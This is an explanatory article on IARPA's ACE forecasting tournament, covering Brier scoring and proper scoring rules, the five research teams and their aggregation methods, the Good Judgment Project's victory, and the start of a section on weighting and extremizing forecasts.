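# IARPA's ACE forecasting program and the origin of superforecasting

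## Why the program was created and how forecasts are scored

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) research program from 2010 to 2015. Its purpose was to find better ways to combine many people's judgments into probabilities for world events, such as whether a president will lose office by a given date. IARPA paid five teams to compete on the same questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won, and its most accurate volunteers became known as superforecasters.

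### An agency that wanted numbers

The US government created IARPA in 2007 under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. IARPA's *Our Mission* traces the decision to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and to a wish for an agency like DARPA, which develops speculative technology for the Defense Department. IARPA funds research that may well fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. It runs no operations itself, and the intelligence agencies take over whatever proves useful. Its program managers work on contracts of three to five years, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps*, and IARPA asks them for measurable goals and independent testing.

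Forecasting suits that style of research because the answers eventually become known. But the agencies' forecasts came in a form nobody could check. Jason Matheny, the program manager who started ACE and later became IARPA's director, explained this to prospective bidders in May 2010. In *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* (Matheny, 2010), he described the community's forecasts as typically qualitative. Individual analysts or small groups made most of them, and the agencies generally did not quantify how much their analysts disagreed.

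*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that readers can take "might happen" to mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. An analyst who writes that a coup "might happen" can therefore claim to have been right whether or not it does. Forecasters in difficulty also have two standard defenses, that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. A probability with a deadline, such as "30% by December 31", rules out most of these excuses. One such forecast proves little, since events with a 30% chance do sometimes happen, but a few hundred make a track record.

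According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, some potential participants and customers resisted the idea of a track record. Analysts seldom have training in quantitative thinking, and they can be reluctant to give numbers that someone will later score. Anonymity made the risk of being scored easier to accept.

The program was created in the hope of avoiding surprises. When George Mason University (2011) announced a $2.2 million contract for the ACE team it led, it cited Pearl Harbor and September 11 as events one would like to have predicted. That goal is much more ambitious than IARPA's written request for forecasts one month to one year ahead. Forecasters also can't assign a probability to an event until someone thinks to ask about it.

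### What Tetlock had found about experts

Tetlock had already spent almost 20 years scoring political forecasts when IARPA took up the problem. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which draws on about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Collins describes the basic method in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it. The expert divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed, so a split of 6, 3 and 1 meant probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Tetlock scored the answers once the outcomes were known.

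The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues add, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (written in 2022 and 2023), that specialists struggled to outperform people from other fields on questions in the specialists' own fields. On leadership turnover, policy changes and economic indicators, the experts also had difficulty beating base-rate extrapolation, which assumes that things will keep changing about as often as they have in the past.

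Tetlock and his co-authors reject the claim, which readers often took from the book, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. An expert who loses to a simple statistical rule may still do far better than chance, and combining the forecasts of many such experts could then be useful. Experts with a low "need for closure" (a taste for firm, settled answers), whom Tetlock called foxes, also outperformed those with a high need for closure, whom he called hedgehogs.

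The study also gave experts little reason to do their best, Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2014. It had no formal competition and no public winners, and Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. The book is therefore decent evidence of how experts forecast when they have little at stake, but it could not show how well people might do with training, regular scores and a contest to win. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said the later tournament put the old results in a new light because it suggested that forecasting talent can be spotted and cultivated.

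### What IARPA asked for

The program began with a public call for ideas on February 1, 2010, with Matheny as the contact. IARPA's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2010) sought forecasts of the form "there is a probability P of event E in time period T", which the agency could later check against events. It also sought questions that pass the "clairvoyance test", citing Tetlock's book for the phrase. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will North Korea become a nuclear power?" fails because it doesn't specify whether an undeclared weapon counts.

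The formal announcement followed on June 30. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010) starts from the observation that for many events relevant to national security there are too few data for a statistical forecast, so estimates have to rest on human judgment. IARPA wanted methods that would do three jobs:

- elicit judgments from more than 1,000 scattered analysts, including whether an event will occur, when, how large it will be, and a rationale of no more than a couple of lines;
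- combine those judgments into a single forecast, using whatever data about the forecasters help to predict accuracy;
- communicate the result, along with the spread of opinion behind it, to users with little background in statistics.

The word "contingent" in the program's name comes from intelligence jargon, in which an "estimate" is a forecast of what will happen and a "contingent estimate" is a forecast of what will happen if something else does. One of IARPA's sample questions asked what growth in the eurozone would be in 2012 if a certain country defaulted on its debt in 2011. Decision-makers need contingent estimates because they want to know what their own actions would lead to. But these forecasts are hard to test, because if the country does not default, nobody learns whether the forecast was any good. IARPA acknowledged in its February request that only one branch of a "what if"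 forecast can be checked against what happens, and Matheny told bidders that there had been virtually no evaluation of methods for making such forecasts.

Matheny's slides of May 2010 listed five one-year periods, but the June announcement listed four, ending in 2014. In July 2011 a public website called Forecasting ACE opened, where anyone could give an opinion on the likelihood of future events, according to Route Fifty's *Intell site tests crowdsourcing's ability to predict future* (2011). *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) dates the first forecasting season from September 2011 to April 2012 and the second from June 2012 to April 2013. The program ended in June 2015.

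### Two methods that were hard to beat

The benchmark IARPA set for the ACE teams to beat was the *unweighted average*, the plain mean of a group's probabilities. If three people say 60%, 70% and 95%, the group's forecast is 75%, regardless of who they are. Program documents call this the unweighted linear opinion pool, or ULinOP.

A *prediction market* produces a single number through trading. People buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 70 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 80% likely expects to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks it is 60% likely sells. The price at which trading settles serves as the market's probability.

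IARPA's case for calling both methods hard to beat was empirical. Research had found individual experts, and groups of experts who talk a question over, consistently less accurate than methods that combine many independent judgments mathematically. Among those methods, the average and the market had held up against rivals across a variety of subjects. (One of the works that IARPA cited for this was, again, Tetlock's book.)

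Some recent studies had improved forecasts by giving certain forecasters more weight, based on their past performance, thinking style, attitude to risk or guesses about what other forecasters know. Nobody had yet tried to find the best weights using detailed data on large numbers of people, so the agency planned to fund that research through ACE.

### The Brier score

Comparing probability forecasts requires a rule for scoring them. ACE used the Brier score (the "quadratic score" in its announcement), which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each possible outcome, the score takes the difference between the probability the forecaster gave it and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), then squares that difference. The squares are added up, and lower scores are better.

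Mellers and colleagues work through the case of a forecaster who says that an event is 90% likely, and so 10% likely not to happen:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62.

A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 2. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens, which makes 0.5 a useful baseline for knowing nothing. Many authors count only the first of the two squares, which halves every score and gives a range from 0 to 1, so it is important to check which version a paper uses before comparing numbers.

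ACE questions stayed open for weeks or months, and forecasters could revise their forecasts during that time. The score was an average over days as well as over questions, which rewarded being right early. Someone who stays at 50% for the first 60 days of a 100-day question, then moves to 90% and turns out to be right, scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.31. Someone who gets to 90% on the first day and stays there scores 0.02.

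A score on a single question can be badly misleading. One question from the first season asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The Good Judgment Project's best forecasters began at roughly 20%, about how often such deaths occur in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as quiet weeks went by. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which settled the question as a yes. Teams with training scored 1.44 on average, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, though the trained teams had made no obvious mistake. This kind of bad luck tends to even out over many questions, which is why it helps to ask a hundred of them.

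The Brier score also helps explain why the unweighted average is so hard to beat. Suppose one forecaster says 60%, another says 90%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.32 and 0.02, which average to 0.17. The mean of their forecasts is 75%, which scores 0.125. If the event does not happen, their scores average 1.17 and the 75% forecast scores 1.125. Either way, the combined forecast scores 0.045 better than the pair's average. Because the Brier score squares errors, the combined forecast has this advantage whenever forecasters disagree. The 90% forecaster still beats the combined forecast when the event happens, but to make use of that, one would have to know beforehand which forecaster to follow.

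### Why honesty is the best strategy

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule: forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, so the forecaster's expected score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50. Hedging at 50% also gives 0.50, and reporting 100% gives 0.60.

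This holds for any belief. If *p* is what the forecaster believes and *q* is what the forecaster reports, the expected score on a yes-or-no question is

2(*q* − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The second term does not depend on the report, so the forecaster cannot change it. The first term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise.

Plenty of reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without the squaring, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Everyone who leaned either way would minimize their expected penalty by claiming certainty, so the forecasts would be reduced to yes or no.

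Other proper rules differ from Brier in how heavily they penalize extreme errors. Mellers and colleagues repeated their main analyses with the two next most widely used rules, the logarithmic (harsher than Brier on overconfidence) and the spherical (more lenient), and their main results held under both. Proper rules encourage honest forecasts from people who want the best expected score, but someone who cares only about finishing first on a leaderboard may do better by gambling on extreme probabilities.

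### Calibration and resolution

An average Brier score measures how far off a forecaster was. Statisticians split it into three parts to see in what way the forecasts were off. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely should happen. *Resolution* is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. *Variability* depends only on the questions. Mellers and colleagues give the example of rain, which is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more.

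In an example with ten forecasts, five are at 80%, and four of those events happen. The other five are at 20%, and one of those events happens. Overall, half of the ten events happen. The arithmetic is easier with the version of the score that counts one outcome, so the doubling comes at the end.

Eight of the forecasts were on the right side and missed by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04 each. The other two missed by 0.8, for 0.64 each. The average is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Here is where that number comes from:

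- Calibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of events that happened at that probability. Four in five is 80% and one in five is 20%, so both gaps are zero, and so is this term.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall rate of 50%. Both gaps are 0.3, which gives 0.09. More is better here, so this term gets subtracted.
- Variability is the overall rate times its complement, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

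The score is then 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. In the two-outcome version that ACE used, each term doubles, so the score is 0.32.

For readers who want the general formula, let *N* be the number of forecasts, *nₖ* the number made at probability *fₖ*, *ōₖ* the share of those events that happened, and *ō* the share that happened overall. Then

one-outcome score = (1/*N*) Σ *nₖ*(*fₖ* − *ōₖ*)² − (1/*N*) Σ *nₖ*(*ōₖ* − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*).

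It helps to keep the same ten events and change what the forecaster says about them.

| Forecasts for the two groups of five | Calibration | Resolution | Variability | One-outcome score | ACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

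Someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless. Someone who says 100% and 0% separates the two groups as well as the first forecaster does, and loses points only for overconfidence. Someone who says 60% and 40% loses just as many points for underconfidence. In principle, anyone who knew about either of these last two habits could adjust the numbers afterwards. The 50% forecasts can't be corrected this way because they contain no information that distinguishes the groups.

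Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster usually looks imperfect in a small sample. If a forecaster gives five events an 80% chance each, and each truly has that chance, exactly four will happen only about 41% of the time. Forecasters also use dozens of different probabilities, so analysts have to group them into bins before calculating how often the events in each bin happened. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) notes that this binning alters the raw data, that the standard decomposition gives biased estimates of the long-run values, and that the size of any one component is often hard to interpret.

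Variability also makes scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. If only one event in ten happens, a person who says 10% every time gets an ACE score of 0.18 without knowing anything about the individual questions. That looks much better than the 0.32 of the skilled forecaster above. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers chose which questions to answer and could have climbed the rankings by picking easy ones, so Mellers and colleagues standardized scores within each question before comparing people.

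## The contest between five research teams

IARPA gave five teams the same questions and let each recruit its own forecasters and choose how to combine their judgments. The team with the most accurate combined forecasts would win.

### The rules

IARPA's June 2010 announcement fixed the questions, the scoring and the targets, and left nearly everything else to the teams. Each team was to nominate 50 questions before every season. The program manager would then send all five teams the same set of about 100 questions a year, which could include some of their suggestions. Most questions would have a yes-or-no answer, but a few would call for a date or a quantity, such as the number of cell phones in use worldwide at the end of 2011. "What if" questions would start in the second year.

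The teams recruited separately, and nobody could volunteer for more than one. Sharing forecasters would have made it hard to tell the teams' methods apart. Some teams had narrower entry rules. KDnuggets' *DAGGRE forecasting project* (2012), a recruitment notice for George Mason University's team, asked for US citizens aged 18 or over who were not taking part in any other ACE study.

Teams could pay people a little for their time, at the same rate for everyone, but they could not offer cash prizes for accuracy, only things like certificates, medals or pins. Each month, active participants on George Mason's team had a chance to win one of 60 gift cards worth $50 each. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project paid $150 to anyone who met a minimum level of participation. The project also published leaderboards of its 20 best scorers,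 so its forecasters competed for status.

Every day, each team sent an independent evaluator one combined probability per question. The evaluator scored the forecasts on each question from the day the teams received it until the day it expired, using the Brier score for questions with discrete outcomes. The benchmark was the unweighted average of forecasts from another group, which the government's evaluators recruited. IARPA wanted the teams to beat that average by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third and more than 50% in the fourth.

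These percentages are reductions in the benchmark's score. If the benchmark scored 0.40 over a year, a team needed 0.32 to meet the first target and 0.20 to meet the third. Even the 20% target was ambitious. Turner and Steyvers mention in *A Wisdom of the Crowd Approach to Forecasting* that some authors thought it impossible to beat the plain average by more than 20%.

IARPA also planned to test whether people could understand the forecasts. By the end of the second year, users of each team's software were supposed to average at least 85% on a multiple-choice test about what its output meant, and 95% a year later.

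### One question from opening to score

One question on George Mason's market was "Will Greece exit the European Union by June 1st, 2012?" It passes the clairvoyance test fairly well, since it names an event and a deadline. The exact wording mattered, because many people at the time were worried about Greece leaving the euro, and the answer would still have been no if Greece had given up the euro but stayed in the EU.

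Greece was still a member on June 1, so the question resolved as no. *Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets* (Berea, Maxwell and Twardy, 2012) reports that the market's average score over the life of the question was 0.106. From March 29 onward the average was 0.0025, because by then the market's estimated chance of an exit was below 10%. Nearly all of the penalty came from the earlier months, when traders thought an exit was more likely.

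(These scores appear to count one outcome only, so they need doubling for comparison with ACE's. The paper gives a score of 0.000124 for a set of forecasts that never went below 1%, and on ACE's scale such forecasts can't score better than 0.0002.)

### Who the teams were

Mellers and her colleagues at the Good Judgment Project call all five research groups university-based, and Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* describes five university-led teams. But IARPA's list of prime contractors, the organizations that held the contracts, includes only two universities.

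| Team | Prime contractor | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| ACES | Applied Research Associates | Estimate how people distort their probabilities, then correct for it |
| SPADE | Charles Stark Draper Laboratory | Ask forecasters about each other as well as about the event |
| DAGGRE | George Mason University | Let traders bet on how events are linked |
| INFORMED | Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group | Combine forecasts using the models behind experts' judgments |
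| Good Judgment Project | University of California, Berkeley | Train forecasters, put them in teams and weight the best more heavily |

The term "university-based" fits many of the scientists. Turner and Steyvers, who worked on the ACES data, were at the University of California, Irvine. Draper's team included professors from MIT and the University of Illinois. Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania supplied partners to both Draper and George Mason. Tetlock and Mellers were at the University of Pennsylvania, although Berkeley is listed as the contractor.

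Neither MIT nor the University of Michigan held a prime contract in the tournament, although popular accounts sometimes say that the Good Judgment Project beat them. "MIT" is probably Draper's team, which was based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and built on the work of the MIT professor Drazen Prelec. "Michigan" is probably the Jacobs team, which appealed for participants on SciStarter, a website that helps researchers find volunteers. The appeal came from a Jacobs Technology group in Ann Arbor, where the University of Michigan is also located, but it doesn't mention a connection with the university.

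### ACES: correcting distorted judgments

Applied Research Associates' team gathered forecasts from the general public through the Forecasting ACE website. Turner and Steyvers assumed that the crowd shares some knowledge of how likely an event is, and that the probabilities people report are distorted versions of it. If forecasters habitually exaggerate, a statistical model can estimate the exaggeration from resolved questions and adjust their forecasts on open ones.

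They tried two models on one month of data, from 817 people and 51 questions. The model in which the distortion depends on the question beat the plain average by 4.7%, while the one in which it depends on the person beat the average by 9.6%.

Neither number seems reliable, though, because only 18 of the 51 questions had resolved and the paper describes no separate set of questions held back for testing. The models also used the outcomes of resolved questions to estimate the probabilities for those same questions, which may have improved their results.

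### SPADE: forecasts about other forecasters

Draper's website asked participants four things about each event:

- whether it would happen;
- how probable it was;
- what the other participants would predict;
- how their own forecast would improve if they had everybody else's knowledge.

The last two questions are meant to identify who knows something. People who say that learning what everyone else knows would not change their answer are claiming to know enough already. The question about other people's predictions fits Prelec's method, which, according to Draper, gives the highest scores to analysts whose predictions agree to a surprising degree. Judging whether agreement is surprising requires knowing how much of it people expected.

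The team's best-documented method is simpler and uses none of this extra information. In *A Sequential Procedure for Aggregation of Expert Judgment Forecasts*, Irvine, Prakash and colleagues start from the fact that people seldom give probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If nine people say 70% and one says 30%, the average is 66%, even though nine of the ten think the event is more likely than not. Irvine and colleagues thought this much agreement justifies a forecast closer to 100%.

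Their rule looks only at which outcome each person's latest forecast favors. It keeps a running total of the evidence, as statisticians do when they want to stop an experiment as soon as the data are clear enough. In the standard form of such a test, the total is

(*n*₁ − *n*₀) × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *n*₁ people lean toward yes, *n*₀ lean toward no, and *p* is the assumed chance that any one of them leans the right way. When the total passes ln((1 − *α*) / *α*), where *α* is the risk of error one is willing to run, the combined forecast jumps to 100%. If it falls as far below zero, the forecast drops to 0%.

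Suppose, for example, that each person leans the right way 60% of the time and the tolerable risk of error is 1%. Each extra vote for yes adds 0.41 to the total, and the threshold is 4.6. A lead of 12 votes is therefore enough, such as 456 to 444 among 900 forecasters.

This is too little evidence for certainty. The arithmetic treats the votes as independent, but forecasters who read the same newspapers make the same mistakes. Each additional vote adds less information as their errors overlap more.

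The rule's output can also change when opinion shifts. Draper's examples include whether Turkey would announce by mid-April 2012 that it had recalled its ambassador to France, and whether Italy would default on or restructure its debt by the end of 2011. On the Italian question, the total moved toward an extreme forecast, then fell back below the threshold into the uncertain zone.

Irvine and colleagues tested the rule on 72 questions from the first season. They found that it could be improved by capping the bold forecasts at 85% and 15%. The mean Brier score fell from 0.171 without the cap to 0.154 with it, an improvement of about 10%. (Both of these scores belong to Draper's rule. Neither is the score of the plain average, which the rule beat on the vast majority of questions.)

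A cap helps because it reduces the penalty for confident mistakes. On ACE's scale, where lower is better, a forecast of 100% scores 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. A forecast capped at 85% scores 0.045 if right and 1.445 if wrong, so it has the better expected score if forecasts of 100% are wrong more than 7.5% of the time.

But the researchers already knew the outcomes when they tried a range of caps and kept the one that scored best on those same 72 questions. A cap chosen that way will usually do somewhat worse on new questions. They intended to use the method the following season, which would have been a fairer test.

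### DAGGRE: bets on linked events

George Mason University's team ran a prediction market. IARPA had ruled out conventional prediction markets as entries because it was using them as a benchmark. The team proposed a combinatorial market, in which people can bet on how one event depends on another. The project was named for "decomposition-based aggregation", and its contract would have been worth nearly $8.2 million if IARPA had funded all four years.

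In an ordinary market, a trader needs someone to trade with. DAGGRE instead used an automated market maker, a program that will always take the other side of a bet. Traders simply change the current probability to whatever they think it should be. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, give the rule for what happens to their points. If a trader moves the probability of an outcome from *p* to *x*, and that outcome occurs, the trader's points change by

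*b* × ln(*x* / *p*),

where *b* is a constant that sets the size of the stakes. With *b* at 100, someone who raises an event from 50% to 80% gains 47 points if it happens and loses 92 if it doesn't. That is a good bet for a trader who believes in the 80% and a bad one for a trader who is bluffing.

The same rule works for conditional bets. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) uses the example of Democrats winning in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Suppose a trader has no idea who will win Pennsylvania but knows that the two states tend to vote alike. The trader can raise the chance of a Democratic win in Ohio, *given* a Democratic win in Pennsylvania, from 50% to 80%. If the Democrats win both states, the trader gains 47 points. If they win Pennsylvania but lose Ohio, the trader loses 92 points. If they lose Pennsylvania, the bet is canceled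 and the trader's points don't change.

The trade also changes the forecast for Ohio. Suppose the Democrats' chance of winning is 60% in Pennsylvania, and 20% in Ohio if they lose Pennsylvania. Before the trade, their overall chance in Ohio was 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38%. Afterward it is 56%. If traders then raise the Pennsylvania forecast to 90% because of good polls, the Ohio forecast rises to 74% even if nobody trades on Ohio.

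World politics has many such links. Berea and colleagues point out that a leader may lose office by dying, losing an election or being overthrown, and that different people know about each. A market that splits the question into these parts lets people bet on the part they understand.

A hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of answers, far too many to store a probability for each. DAGGRE's software instead used a Bayesian network, a diagram that records only which events directly affect which others, and calculated the probabilities of combinations when needed.

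It also had to work out how much each trader could afford to lose. Laskey and colleagues describe someone who pays $7 for a contract worth $10 if an event happens, and $3 for one worth $10 if it doesn't. That person is certain to get $10 back, so the market should let them spend it right away. Finding such guarantees among hundreds of linked bets is hard, and much of the team's technical work went into doing it quickly.

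Berea and colleagues report that their market "substantially beat" a plain average in the first year, but they give no percentage. This was the team's "flat" market, in which traders could bet only on separate events. The economist Robin Hanson, a member of the team, wrote in *We can do low treewidth combinatorial prediction markets* (Overcoming Bias, 2012) that the combinatorial version was still a few months from going live. The first-year result is therefore no evidence for combinatorial betting, the feature that made DAGGRE unusual.

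The team tried a Bayesian network on the question of whether Greece would leave the EU. Greece could leave by withdrawing or by being expelled, and expulsion would need the other members to agree. The modelers guessed an 80% chance that Germany would not propose expulsion and a 90% chance that the others would follow Germany's vote. They fed the market's latest estimates on withdrawal and on Germany into the network, which then calculated the probability of an exit.

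From March 29, the network scored 0.00003 and the market scored 0.0025, both nearly perfect. Traders had already settled on the right answer and could not go below 1%. With the same limit applied to the network, its score was 0.00012, still much lower than the market's. On a single question that resolves as no, the forecast closest to zero scores best, whether or not there were good reasons for it.

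### INFORMED and the Good Judgment Project

Much less is known about the Jacobs team's system, INFORMED (short for "INterrelated FOrecasts Reflecting Models behind Experts' Decisions"). The appeal on SciStarter advertised novel ideas that went well beyond the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing their colleagues', but did not explain them.

The Good Judgment Project tried many methods at once, which made it less dependent than its rivals on any one idea being right. About 30 researchers ran it. Mellers told Communications of the ACM that they randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, in teams or in prediction markets. They also trained some forecasters, moved the best into elite teams, and combined everyone's forecasts with an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records.

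### The result and its many percentages

The Good Judgment Project won both of the first two seasons, but there are at least four published versions of its margin of victory.

- *About 70%.* The government case study *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* gives this as the project's improvement over the benchmark, the plain average of a separate group, after two years.
- *More than 50%.* Steven Rieber, an IARPA program manager, gave this figure for the project's lead over "the control group".
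- *60% and 40%.* Tetlock and colleagues write that the project's best algorithms beat the plain average of a control group by 60% and other teams by 40%. They also report that those algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts.
- *35% to 72%.* Good Judgment Inc., the company that later grew out of the project, claims this lead over the rival teams on a page preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The First Championship Season*. It refers to the simple median of the superforecasters' forecasts, with no algorithm applied.

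The figures of 70%, more than 50% and 60% measure the project's accuracy against ordinary forecasters. The 40% measures it against the other research teams, and the company's range measures only its best people against those teams. "72% more accurate" and "70% more accurate" therefore measure different things, so they don't confirm each other.

Even the comparisons with ordinary forecasters may use different baselines. The government's evaluators recruited the people used for IARPA's benchmark. Tetlock and colleagues describe their control group as forecasters randomly assigned to work alone without training. If these were the project's own volunteers, the 60% excludes any advantage the project had from attracting better forecasters, while IARPA's 70% includes it.

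The figures are also hard to reconcile. According to the case study, the project's improvement was greater than that of the other four teams combined. If the four teams' improvements added up to less than 70%, they averaged under 18% each, below even the first-year target. But if the benchmark scored 100 and the project scored 30, where lower is better, the superforecasters' median would also score about 30, because the company says it was almost indistinguishable from the project's best algorithm. A rival that the median beat by 35% would then score 46, which is 54% better than the benchmark and enough to meet IARPA's fourth-year target.

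That would leave the other three teams with almost no improvement between them. This is possible, but the percentages more likely come from different seasons or different calculations. IARPA's 70% is the best answer to the program's question because it uses the official benchmark and comes from the agency rather than the winner. The company's range is marketing and omits the rival teams' scores.

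### Why the contest ended early

IARPA announced plans for four seasons of competition. Mellers said that after the second season, IARPA suspended the other four teams' contracts and paid the Good Judgment Project to continue for two more years.

IARPA's contracts guaranteed only the first year. After that, it could decide each year whether to pay for another, depending on results, priorities and available money. It had warned that it would drop teams offering only "minor enhancements to the current state of the art". According to Tetlock and colleagues, the superforecasters' averaged forecasts beat the fourth-year target in the second year. Good Judgment Inc. says that IARPA stopped the competition because the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead. This is the winner's account, but it fits IARPA's terms.

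George Mason's team kept at least some of its funding. *Sign up for DAGGRE to improve science & technology forecasting* (2013), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reported that DAGGRE would move from geopolitics to science and technology. The slides *SciCast*, by Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, show that IARPA supported the resulting market, SciCast, under the same contract number. So only one team went on competing in geopolitical forecasting, but it was not the only one to receive more money.

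Ending the contest saved money, but it meant the teams could no longer be compared. DAGGRE's combinatorial market had barely started when the second season finished, and nobody found out what the other teams could have done with two more years of practice.

### What a win can show

The Good Judgment Project won twice, on more than 200 questions in all, which is strong evidence that it had the best forecasting system of the five. Luck could decide a few questions, but it is a poor explanation for a lead this large over two years. The result can't show which part of the system was responsible.

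The teams differed in almost everything, including who took part. The case study reports that four of the five had trouble recruiting and keeping enough people, because forecasting took about an hour a week. More than 1,000 people volunteered for DAGGRE, but about 300 were active each month (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013, *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*). Draper had 900 to 1,000 active participants and found it hard to recruit people with relevant expertise. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of people.

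A larger pool helps more with finding exceptional forecasters than with improving the average forecast, which gains little once a few dozen people have contributed. The project drew its elite teams from the top 2% of its forecasters, which gave it five teams of 12 in the second season, whereas a pool of 300 would have supplied only six people.

Education probably does not explain the difference. About 60% of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters had graduate degrees, but so did more than half of Draper's. Nationality might have played some part. Draper's participants were all US citizens, compared with 74% of the Good Judgment Project's (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

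Persistence seems the better explanation. Many of the project's volunteers spent dozens of hours a week on forecasting for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. At Draper, very few participants ever updated a forecast. Since ACE scored forecasts on every day that a question was open, a team with outdated forecasts would fall behind each time the news changed, however good its algorithm was.

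Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly 10% of their forecasters' advantage over those in other programs to recruitment and retention, which suggests that these were a real but minor cause. But nobody assigned volunteers to the five teams at random, so the estimate is less reliable than an experimental result. Retention was also partly a result of the project's methods. People may have stayed because they enjoyed their teams and liked seeing their scores improve, in which case it makes little sense to count retention and the project's design as separate causes.

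IARPA had anticipated part of this problem. It asked for volunteers who broadly resembled intelligence analysts, and warned that a method that depended on the particular people recruited to test it would be unlikely to work inside the agencies. An agency can copy an algorithm or a training course much more easily than it can assemble a crowd of hobbyists who check the news from Zimbabwe every evening.

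For the same reason, DAGGRE's defeat is weak evidence that markets are worse than surveys. The Good Judgment Project ran prediction markets too, and DAGGRE had fewer people. A fair test of two ways to combine forecasts would apply both to the same forecasts. Draper and ACES did this when they compared their methods with the plain average of their own participants' forecasts, so their small studies are more informative about combining forecasts than the final ranking is.

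Some of the losing teams' work was also useful to other researchers. Tetlock and colleagues mention a way to tell which members of a crowd improve its forecasts, and methods that correct people's overconfidence or underconfidence before averaging. Another method deals with probabilities that don't add up to 100%, as when someone gives three candidates for one office chances of 40%, 50% and 30%. A team could discover any of these methods and still finish far behind if too few of its volunteers logged in.

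## Combining many forecasts into one

IARPA wanted one probability per question per day, so the Good Judgment Project had to turn the forecasts of a large crowd into a single number. Its algorithm had four steps:

- count recent forecasts more than old ones;
- count people more if they have forecast well before or show other signs of knowing the subject;
- average the forecasts using those weights;
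- move the average away from 50%, toward 0% or 100%.

Researchers call the last step *extremizing*. It can produce a forecast closer to 0% or 100% than any individual's, which looks suspicious at first. The project's researchers were surprised that it worked and spent years trying to find out why.

### Weighting the forecasts

A forecast from last month may predate an election or a ceasefire, so *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives older forecasts less weight. It multiplies a forecast's weight by 0.6 for each day that passes, so the weight falls to 0.36 after two days and to 0.08 after five. When someone makes a new forecast, it replaces all of that person's earlier ones.

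Suppose one person says 80% today, another said 60% two days ago, and a third said 40% five days ago. The plain mean is 60%, while the weighted mean is (1 × 80 + 0.36 × 60 + 0.08 × 40) / 1.44, or about 73%.

Only the relative ages of the forecasts matter. If everyone last updated a week ago, all the weights have shrunk equally and the average doesn't change. But one forecast from today counts as much as 13 from five days ago, so a few people who log in every day can outweigh a large crowd that doesn't. The value 0.6 isn't special, and Baron and colleagues used other weights in other analyses.

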